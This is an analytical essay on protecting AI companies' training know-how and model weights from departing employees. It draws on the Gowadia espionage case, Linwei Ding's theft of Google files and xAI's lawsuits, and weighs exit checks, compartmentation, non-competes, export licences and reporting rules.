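The best-known scheme for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. It describes 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, Lahav's company. Level one should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to spend. Level three should stop criminal groups and the AI company's own insiders. Level five should have a plausible chance against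 a top-priority operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion, by one of the most capable states.

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and expand an appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) substantially extended the scheme to cover the techniques and design know-how behind the models. Its "insights" include methods in people's heads as well as those in code and documents.

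Weights are comparatively easy to guard because a company can keep them in a few places. In the 2024 scheme, they stay on servers and off laptops from level two upwards. The company can then let fewer people open them, limit how much data leaves the servers, and log who does what.

The limit on copying works because the model file is so big. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the servers send out at most one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, and someone reading the logs would have a fair chance of noticing. A five-kilobyte description of how the company trained the model would take five milliseconds to copy.

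None of these controls affects what people remember. Engineers who aren't allowed to copy the finished weights can still learn the method by writing the training code. A log shows that someone opened a document but not what they remember of it. Closing a departing employee's account ends access to new information but, like Gowadia's debriefing, doesn't remove what the person already knows. A company can prevent people from learning a secret by dividing the work between teams, but it has to do so long before anyone resigns.

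Some internal AI tools make such divisions harder to keep. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a sensitive method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. That employee may then leave knowing more than the access records show.

They also listed former employees as a separate threat, which the 2024 report had not done. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit this route. In coding the experts' comments, the authors gave a 30-minute call as an example of how someone might pass on an insight, and noted that knowing what does not work is important.

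I would trust these experts more on how secrets leak than on which secrets are worth having. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, while most worked on security of some kind. The paper also does not try to estimate the damage from losing any particular insight. Its one example of a former employee is unnamed but is plainly Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied files while he still worked there.

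### Ding and the Google files

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

The reported size of the theft depends on what people counted. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at one stage and more than 1,000 at another, while the jury found that the former Google engineer had stolen over 2,000 pages, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The published descriptions do not mention model weights, so even perfect control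 of the weights would not have stopped him.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Like Gowadia, Ding used an employer's achievement to make a new venture credible. The pitch also suggests that he was offering his experience as well as the contents of the files. But the charges concerned the files, and no court had to decide what he could have rebuilt from memory.

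A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The timing of other events probably explains much of this ruling. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, months after he had finished uploading, so the application was weak evidence of his intent while he was copying.

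On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this did not reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against his conviction.

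### The engineers who left xAI

Eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its rival OpenAI in the summer of 2025. In *XAI V. OpenAI*, the trade secrets lawyer Tishler (2026) writes that xAI alleged two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reported that xAI had accused all eight of taking code. Tishler's account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

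xAI sued Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. A court temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Tishler points out that this early victory weakened xAI's later case against OpenAI. Li never started work there, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

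xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former staff did and not what OpenAI did. All xAI could point to, she wrote, was eight employees "who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again in March, and on 15 June she dismissed the case for good. Neither ruling decided whether Li or Fraiture had taken anything.

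The June ruling deals most directly with know-how. xAI now argued that OpenAI had tried to get secrets from Li by asking about his past projects during recruitment. Lin answered that such questions are a routine part of hiring, and that if they counted as encouraging theft, employers would risk being sued whenever they asked a candidate about earlier work (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). An interviewer can lawfully ask an engineer what they worked on, and a good answer will often contain some know-how, but the ruling does not entitle the candidate to reveal trade secrets.

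OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson, had argued that xAI was relying on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. Many jurisdictions accept this doctrine, which lets a company sue when a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the company's secrets. California, where many AI companies operate, rejects it. A company there has to show that someone acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Showing that someone is likely to use a secret is not enough, and in the Californian cases Tishler cites, neither is showing merely that they possess it.

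A company that correctly suspects former staff of taking its know-how may still be unable to prove it. It can discover that a customer list was stolen when a rival starts calling its customers. Tishler argues that it is much harder to tell from outside whether a rival's model drew on a particular training method, because the evidence is inside the rival's systems. Even those systems may contain no copied file if a former employee remembered the method.

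In other departures, nobody has alleged theft. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new AI laboratory. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the laboratory's chief scientist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, but OpenAI did not at the time publicly accuse the recruits of taking files. The recruits must have taken a great deal of know-how with them. The reported offers suggest that Meta valued them highly, but don't show how much it was paying for what they already knew and how much for their future work.

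Companies sue, and prosecutors bring charges, when there is a record of copying, so the court cases are a biased sample. The cases of Ding and the xAI engineers show that people take files, but not how much knowledge people take in their heads. The lack of cases about remembered knowledge does not mean that the amount is small.

### What the methods are worth to a rival

Some people think training methods are worth at least as much to a rival as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights give a rival one working model, while a better method can improve every model it trains afterwards. They call some insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Others think that ideas spread anyway, and that rivals mainly lack computing power, data and experienced teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept much of this, since they say a stolen training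 recipe is valuable only to someone with the means to carry it out.

For the value of methods, they rely on an estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate holds, a company whose methods are m months ahead needs less computing power than its rival by a factor of

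2^(m/8)

A four-month lead gives a factor of 1.4, a one-year lead gives 2.8, and a two-year lead gives 8. Even a factor of 1.4 is valuable when a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

However, the estimate averages all the improvements in the field, secret and published, without separating the two. No single person knows them all, so the estimate does not show how much one departing employee could take. It also stops in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

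According to the RAND paper, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods bring a further threefold gain each year, so effective computing power grows about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 40% of that growth and extra hardware for about 60%. A rival who learned every new method but bought no more chips would still fall behind by a factor of five each year.

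The Chinese company DeepSeek offers evidence both for and against the view that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. According to public reports cited in the RAND paper, its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, although it trained them with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the company's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Besides its ideas, DeepSeek had a large computing cluster and a team able to use it. Its success also doesn't show that it got those ideas from anyone's former staff.

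Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helped to make chatbots usable. The RAND report suggests that an adversary who had obtained the method before publication would have gained an advantage with every later model. But researchers, including some at OpenAI, published the core technique in 2017, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until more than five years later, although anyone could have read about the technique in the meantime. This delay is good evidence for the view that ideas are not the obstacle.

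A paper is weaker evidence about know-how, because it leaves out much of what makes a method work. A team also needs to know how to collect the judgements, which settings make training unstable and what its predecessors tried without success. A departing researcher could supply these missing details. Gowadia's sense of how much thrust to give up for cooling was this kind of knowledge.

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. This suggests that a leading company cannot keep its advantage for long, but it does not show how others catch up. They might discover the same methods independently, read about them, train on the leading model's answers or hire the people who developed them. If hiring is a major reason, departing staff help explain why the lag is short, so the short lag is not evidence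 that they don't matter. The lag is also an average for whole models, and a company may keep one method to itself for much longer.

I tentatively think the relative value of methods and weights depends on who receives them. A large rival with its own data centres may well gain more from methods, since it can apply them to each new model and has less need of somebody else's weights. A small group without a data centre cannot train a leading model however much it knows, so the weights would be worth far more to it. Techniques applied after the main training are an exception. They are often cheap, and a small team could use them to improve a model it had downloaded legally.

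China was like the large rival, since it already had a missile and somewhere to test nozzles. Gowadia's advice would have been useless to a country without a missile programme.

### How long the knowledge lasts

Gowadia could still sell his knowledge seventeen years after he left Northrop. Ho and colleagues estimate that language model methods double in efficiency about every eight months. If that rate held for seventeen years, methods would improve by a factor of 2^(204/8), or about 47 million. The figure isn't a serious forecast, but it shows that knowledge of language model methods loses value much faster than knowledge of stealth design, and a method from 2009 would have no commercial value today.

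Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight can lose its value in two ways, either because something better replaces it or because someone else discovers it. Companies still use the transformer, the design behind most current language models, but it gives none of them an advantage because Google researchers published it in 2017 and every company has it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years.

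Gowadia's knowledge was slow to go out of date and slow to become public. Hot gas behaves now as it did in 1986. An aircraft stays in service for decades, and its lock-on range stays roughly the same until someone changes the aircraft or its exhaust. Secrecy also kept the few people who knew the subject from publishing. Even old knowledge is useful to a buyer who is far behind, but in AI such a buyer can more cheaply download an open model and read the papers. Chinese engineers had no equivalent for stealth nozzles in 2003.

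Some AI knowledge could nevertheless last. The periods in the table are rough judgements and do not come from measurements.

| What the leaver knows | How long it might stay useful | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for one training run | Months | New models and chips need new settings |
| An unpublished training method | Months to a few years | Others may discover or replace it |
| Design of a chip or data centre | Several years | Hardware is slow and expensive to replace |
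| A weakness in a company's security | Until the company fixes it | It is a fact about a system still in use |
| Which research directions failed | A few years, sometimes longer | A failed idea may work later with more computing power |
| How to design experiments and diagnose a failing run | Possibly a whole career | It depends little on any one model |

Of the items in the table, the security weakness is most like a lock-on range. Both are short, specific facts that are easy to remember and that help an attacker until the system changes. But an AI company can change its passwords and network in weeks, while the Air Force could not easily redesign a bomber's exhaust.

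Skill in running experiments is closer to what Gowadia did in China, where he helped with tests and explained the results. It probably lasts longer than anything else in the table, and it is the hardest to call a secret. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs fail will be better at the next one wherever they work. An employer that claimed to own this skill would be claiming most of what makes the researcher employable.

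Knowledge that soon goes out of date can still be important. If AI systems improve very fast, a lead of a few months may matter more than a lead of several years did in aircraft design. But because the knowledge dates quickly, a company has more to lose from a researcher who goes straight to a rival than from one who goes there five years later. In Gowadia's case, the long delay between leaving Northrop and selling what he knew did not protect anyone. The periods in the table would lengthen if progress slowed or if the leading companies stopped publishing.

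### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that Gowadia had a lifelong legal duty to keep classified information secret, while most AI know-how is not classified. If anyone owns that know-how, it is a company, which has to protect it through contracts and trade secret law. Information stops being a trade secret when it becomes generally known, so a researcher's duty to protect it may weaken as others in the field learn it.

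The export rules for military items are unlikely to fill the gap. They covered Gowadia because he was helping with a missile. A researcher who explains to a foreign company how to train a chatbot more cheaply is not obviously helping with a military item, even if that country's army later uses the same method. If the researcher worked on a classified defence project or advises on a weapon, the rules Gowadia was convicted under could apply with little change.

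The difference in sentences shows how much it matters whether someone meant to benefit a foreign government, although the two cases differ in many other ways. Gowadia received 32 years for two files he had written himself, while Ding received less than a year for taking thousands of pages. A foreign government paid Gowadia for work on its missile, whereas Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit one when he copied the files.

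People also disagree about whether AI know-how should stay where it is. Hardly anyone in the United States would have argued that the public gained when China learned to hide a missile's heat. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society gains when a method for training cheaper models spreads. The answer may differ between a technique that improves medical reasoning and one that makes it easier to build a weapon of mass destruction. When a researcher moves from one company to another, the public may benefit even though the first company loses.

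Gowadia had no lawful way to sell the secret part of what he knew to a foreign customer. AI researchers can lawfully take their skills to a dozen employers, who will pay well for them and, in California, can ask about their past work. The researchers therefore have less reason to sell secrets to a foreign government, but they also take know-how out of AI companies routinely and legally, on a scale that a stealth programme would never have allowed.

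## Measures for departing staff, tested against the Gowadia case

Several of the usual measures for departing staff already applied to Gowadia when he left Northrop. He had signed a reminder of his duties, he was bound for life to keep the government's secrets, and he needed a licence to help a foreign military. These measures did not stop him, although prosecutors later used the licence rule to win five of their fourteen convictions.

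Gowadia kept papers at home, put B-2 figures in sales letters, and designed a nozzle for China, all of which better measures might have prevented. A measure that works against one of these may be useless against another, because the papers were physical objects, the figures were short enough to remember, and the nozzle depended mostly on know-how.

### Return of documents and exit checks

On or before a departing employee's last day, the employer closes their accounts, collects laptops and papers, and asks them to sign a statement that they have no work material at home. Many employers also search the logs for unusual copying in the weeks before the resignation. Employers need no special law to do this, because the material belongs to them, but they can't search anyone's home without a court's help.

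An exit check was in principle the right measure for Gowadia's papers. Northrop and Los Alamos would both have had to carry one out, since the papers dated from his time at each. A register of numbered documents might have shown that an original was missing, but not that he had traced a graph from it. An exit check also would not have kept the B-2 figure out of the Swiss fax if he had remembered it.

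Harold Martin's case suggests that determined people can get past such checks even in intelligence work. He took classified material home over about twenty years while working for seven government contractors in turn, so he must have left several jobs during that time. The FBI found the material in 2016, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for keeping national defence information.

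Staff at AI companies do nearly all their work on computers that can log each download, an advantage Northrop lacked in the 1980s. The logs are less useful against someone who changes the form of the material before taking it. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, much as Gowadia traced his graphs.

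The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) tells agencies to work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations, including from insider threats. It has no specific rule for people who have already left.

### Compartmentation

Compartmentation means dividing secret work so that each person learns only the part they need. It is the only measure here that reduces what departing staff remember, and employers are free to use it.

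Withholding information could hardly have kept the know-how behind the nozzle from Gowadia, because nobody can design an exhaust without learning why some shapes work better than others. But he told the jury that he and his colleagues had designed the bomber without considering lock-on. If so, managers could have withheld the lock-on range from the designers with little harm to the work. Even then, he could have made a good estimate of it from the bomber's heat output.

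Staff work more slowly when they aren't told what their work is for. The physicist Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975) describes young technicians at the wartime laboratory who ran calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing the purpose of the numbers. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of the gain came from better methods of running the machines, but Feynman thought the technicians had found those methods because they now understood the job.

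OpenAI has adopted a version of this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company used "information tenting" to limit who knew about sensitive projects. While it was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the work in shared offices only with others in the project's "tent". This should reduce what most departing staff can take, but it does little about the people at the centre of a project, whom rivals most want to hire. It also makes it harder for staff to notice a safety problem in work they aren't allowed to see.

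### Secrecy agreements and trade-secret suits

Gowadia's lifelong duty of secrecy covered his papers, the B-2 figures and any older secrets he used for the nozzle. It prevented none of his disclosures, but it was useful afterwards because he could not plausibly claim that nobody had told him about it.

AI companies rely on contracts and on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets an owner sue anyone who wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a customer list was protected whether a former employee had copied it or memorised it. An AI researcher who recites an unpublished training recipe from memory to a new employer could be liable on the same reasoning.

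The law gives a company much less help before anything leaks. Under the 2016 Act, a court may not stop someone from taking a job. It may set conditions on the job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". California's courts have also limited how broadly confidentiality agreements can apply. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms, which were so broad that they would have barred a former employee from his field for life.

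A company can therefore protect a specific remembered fact, like the lock-on range, if it can prove that someone disclosed it. It has very little claim to the kind of general skill that Gowadia used for the nozzle.

Secrecy agreements can also silence people who have something the public should know. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. After Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Dropping the ban on criticism did not weaken the company's security, because such a ban does not protect training methods.

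Lawmakers and at least one company have since tried to let staff give warnings while still protecting secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to use contracts to stop staff who manage critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In that month's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause would leave current and former staff free to raise safety concerns in public.

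These exceptions would not have covered Gowadia, who disclosed secrets to customers. They also need not weaken protection for training methods much, since a researcher can usually report a danger without telling the public how to reproduce the model.

### Non-competes and paid notice periods

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a fixed time. During a paid notice period, which British employers call garden leave, the employee stays on the payroll but does no work and may not start another job. Employers use both measures to give the employee's knowledge time to go out of date.

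An ordinary non-compete lasts a year or two, so it would have expired long before Gowadia started work on the Chinese nozzle. China was also not a competitor of Northrop in the usual sense. A clause that covered this work would have had to ban him from infrared work for life.

Garden leave might do more in AI than it would have done in Gowadia's case, because AI methods go out of date quickly. If a researcher's knowledge would put a rival four months ahead of where it would otherwise be, six months of leave would use up that lead. But the researcher would still have almost all of their skill in diagnosing failing training runs.

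Whether an AI company can use these clauses depends on where it is. California has refused to enforce nearly all employee non-competes since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also voided those signed in other states. By contrast, a July 2025 Florida law allows non-competes and garden leave of up to four years for well-paid staff. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect. The commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge unfair agreements one at a time.

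British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the London-based AI lab, was holding some staff to non-competes of six months and some senior researchers to a year, on pay. Google replied that it used them selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people there contacted him every week in despair about how to escape the clauses. In November 2025 the British government published a paper on options for reform, which ranged from limiting the length of non-competes to banning them.

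Research on non-competes gives some support to California's policy. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors there with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes, and found that Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change jobs. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow fields, as most AI researchers are.

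A later study, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), covered many more changes in the law and found that an average-sized increase in the enforceability of noncompetes reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Patents are a poor measure of innovation in AI, where companies keep many methods secret or publish them as papers. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when they could hold on to staff, but fewer new companies started. A country that wants a few well-funded laboratories to keep their secrets might accept that trade-off, but it would probably get fewer new laboratories.

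### Licences for helping a foreign military

American export rules require an American to get a licence before training a foreign force, and the policy is to refuse licences for China. The rules cover even informal instruction, so in theory an American pilot breaks the law as soon as he starts teaching in China, even if he carries no documents and teaches from memory.

Two prosecutions of former American pilots are testing this. Neither has reached a verdict.

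Daniel Duggan flew for the US Marine Corps, became an Australian citizen and later lived in China. American prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012, while he worked for a private flight school there. He denies the allegations. Baird Maritime's *Former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military loses extradition appeal* lists four charges: one of conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, and two export charges and one of conspiring to launder money, which carry up to twenty years each. Prosecutors allege that he received about nine payments totalling 88,000 Australian dollars, according to the Associated Press's *Australian judge rejects US Marine pilot’s appeal against extradition to US* (2026).

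Australian police arrested Duggan in October 2022, and the attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024. His lawyers argued that his alleged conduct had not been a crime in Australia at the time. In April 2026 a judge rejected the challenge, ruling that Australia did not have to refuse extradition on that ground. On 4 December 2026 officials drove him to Sydney airport to hand him over, but his lawyers got a last-minute court order, according to The Straits Times' *US extradition of ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots halted at Sydney airport* (2026). They argued that Australia had missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him. The order blocked his surrender until 11 December, when a court was due to hear that argument. By then he had spent four years in custody without a trial.

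Gerald Brown, a former US Air Force pilot, went to China in December 2023 and stayed for more than two years. Federal agents arrested him in Indiana on 25 February 2026. He was charged with providing and conspiring to provide defence services to Chinese military pilots without authorisation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026). He pleaded not guilty, and a court released him on bail in April, according to Hindustan Times' *The former Air Force pilot who was allegedly recruited to train China’s military*. His lawyers say the prosecution "dramatically misconstrues" his work. Rempfer (2026), in *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say*, described the allegations as selling state secrets, but the announced charge was not espionage.

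The allegations against Brown involve documents as well as expertise. Prosecutors say he met Chinese military intelligence officials at least ten to fifteen times, travelled to South Korea in 2024 to collect documents that interested China, and let officials copy data from his devices when he returned. If a jury convicts him, it may be hard to tell how much the teaching alone mattered.

It is also unclear how much Brown knew that was worth teaching. His last relevant job was instructing pilots in an F-35 simulator. Peter Layton, a former Australian air force officer, pointed out that Brown may have taught only basic flying there, "so possibly no tactics". Carl Schuster, a former American intelligence officer, thought even the basics would be useful to China. Both spoke to Lendon (2026) for *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military*.

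A rule about services is supposed to make that disagreement irrelevant, because prosecutors have to prove that the training took place, not that any of it was secret. Their evidence suits this. Investigators noticed Duggan through his e-mails to Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who recruited Western pilots, and much of the published case against Brown consists of chat messages about the job. But the judge at Gowadia's trial told jurors that his services to China had to be outside the public domain. If judges in the pilot cases say the same, prosecutors will have to show what the instructor taught.

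The Test Flying Academy of South Africa says it teaches only from open sources or material its customers supply, according to AVweb's *Company Defends Training Chinese Pilots*. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Forfeiture Action Against Two Anti-Submarine Warfare Crew Trainers*, an FBI official accused the school of illegally exporting American simulator technology and of recruiting former NATO pilots to train China's military. These are allegations too. Su Bin, the only person in this circle to have been convicted, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal data from American defence contractors.

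Britain had no such rule in 2022. About 30 former British military pilots were then training Chinese forces for salaries of around £240,000, and an official said nobody was thought to have broken the Official Secrets Act, according to Delfi's *Mēģinot gūt zināšanas par rietumvalstu lidaparātiem, Ķīna vervē bijušos britu militāros pilotus*. Janes' *TFASA defends recruitment of former RAF pilots for Chinese training programme* reported the flight school's claim that the British defence ministry had been fully aware of its business. If that is true, officials may have tolerated the work partly because they had no law to stop it. In 2023 Parliament passed the National Security Act, which allows prosecution of former personnel who train foreign militaries, according to ANI's *Western "traitors" help boost PLA pilot training*.

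Enforcement of the American rule has been slow. Prosecutors indicted Duggan in 2016 or 2017 (the accounts differ) for work that had ended by 2012, and he had not faced a court in the United States by December 2026. If the allegations are true, the rule did not deter Duggan or Brown. It may have deterred others, but people who turn down such jobs rarely appear in any record.

Gowadia's case is the better precedent, because a jury convicted him under the licence rule for both the nozzle work and the three sales letters. But the rule could not have kept the papers out of his house, and prosecutors used it only after he had made six trips to China.

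AI companies cannot impose licence requirements, but governments have begun to apply them to computing. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military staff agreed to pay $1.68 million to settle criminal charges that they had supplied hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they exported nothing. In May 2025 the department issued guidance warning that Americans may need a licence to help train an AI model for a Chinese party if they know the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

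This leaves out commercial AI work, which is most AI work. Extending the rule to ordinary chatbots would make much normal research conversation a possible crime, and a civilian method can end up in a military system without its inventor knowing. These rules also apply to "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, so they usually wouldn't cover a researcher on a temporary visa who goes home and teaches what they remember.

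### Reporting foreign work after a clearance ends

Americans with security clearances must report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, but only while they hold the clearance. In 2022, Congress added a longer-lasting duty for people who had held certain intelligence posts. They must report work for a foreign government for five years after leaving. They may not do such work for the first 30 months, and the ban is permanent for China and a few other countries.

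Gowadia was an engineer, not an intelligence officer, so the law would not have applied to him. If it had applied from the end of his clearance in 1997, the five years would have run out in 2002, before his first trip to China and possibly before the Swiss fax, but they would have covered his Australian contract, which began in 2001. A truthful report would have told security officials that a former B-2 engineer was selling heat suppression abroad, and they could have asked what he was using as sales material.

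Gowadia might well have lied in any required report, since he hid foreign income from the tax authorities. But a false or missing report is far easier to prove than the disclosure of a secret. Prosecutors could have used the Australian payments to show the breach without discussing classified figures in court.

Australia has gone further than the United States. A 2024 law requires many former defence staff to get permission before working for a foreign military or government, with exceptions for a few close allies and a maximum penalty of twenty years in prison. The law combines reporting with licensing, and officials can refuse permission before the work starts. It would be the strongest of these rules for someone in Gowadia's position, provided the requirement lasted for decades.

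An AI company could require in its contracts that departing staff report new jobs, and some employers outside AI ask people who leave to name their next employer. The company would have trouble enforcing the clause against someone who had moved abroad, and it would mostly learn what it could have read on the person's public profile.

Someone also has to decide who belongs on a list of people who must report or whom investigators should watch. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is a well-documented example of how this choice can go wrong. The department said the program targeted economic espionage, but many cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or affiliations. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted.

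Some of the failures were serious. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA. His first trial ended without a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in 2021. Prosecutors also charged Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but dropped the case in January 2022. Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas was cleared in 2024, five years after his arrest, when an appeals court overturned his last remaining conviction.

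An earlier case is closer to Gowadia's. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing the design of a restricted device with colleagues in China. They dropped the charges four months later, after other physicists explained that his e-mails were about a different device. Investigators had misunderstood the science, and any rule that requires agents to separate general expertise from secrets carries the same risk.

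The damage went beyond the defendants. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The sample was not random, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Even so, if a policy drives researchers to China, they take more know-how with them than most spies could pass on.

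Birthplace would also have been a poor guide in the cases discussed here. Gowadia, who worked for China, was born in India, Duggan in Boston and Brown in South Carolina. Their debts, grievances or lost jobs were better warnings, although thousands of people have those and never sell military know-how.

### Pay and continued employment

Employers can also give people a reason not to sell what they know. Gowadia fell out with his government over a project that went on without him, and he had expected to earn $2 million from it. Brown had lost three jobs and his pilot's licence, and he wrote that he couldn't wait to fly a fighter again. Another contract might have kept either man busy, but neither case proves it, and Gowadia kept looking for customers while Australia was paying him.

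The best evidence comes from the former Soviet Union, where, after the collapse, the United States, the European Union and Japan paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they would not work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in such a country, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, and the grants may have gone to scientists who were already closer to the West. Still, the programme was cheap compared with the weapons it was meant to prevent.

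AI companies rely heavily on pay, mainly to stop staff from leaving for rivals. The Verge reported that in August 2025 OpenAI awarded special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about a thousand researchers and engineers. A rival company can match such sums, though few foreign intelligence services could. Pay also works best on people the company wants to keep. A newly dismissed employee, as Brown was, gets no bonus and may have the strongest grudge.

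China has reportedly used restrictions as well as rewards. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports. Such limits help contain even the knowledge people carry in their memory, because they keep those people at home. A democratic government could hardly impose them on civilians who had committed no crime, and a company that tried would have trouble hiring.

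The table compares each measure with what Gowadia did. The judgements assume that each measure was applied competently, though often it was not.

| Measure | His kept papers | His sales letters | His nozzle work | Use to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit checks | Might have caught them | Only if the figure came from a document | Little effect | Good for files, useless for memory |
| Compartmentation | Fewer papers to take | Might have reduced the figure to a guess | Little effect | Some, but it slows research |
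| Secrecy agreements and suits | Applied, but did not stop him | Applied, but did not stop him | Covered old secrets, not general skill | Good for specific secrets, if it can prove disclosure |
| Non-competes and paid notice | None | None | None, after seventeen years | A delay of months, mostly unavailable in California |
| Licences for military help | None while they stayed at home | Led to convictions | Led to convictions | None directly; a government would have to act |
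| Reporting foreign work | None | Might have exposed his foreign sales first | Only if the duty lasted more than five years | Weak, because it rests on a contract |
| Pay and continued work | None | Possible, but unproven | Possible, but unproven | Already common, but expensive |
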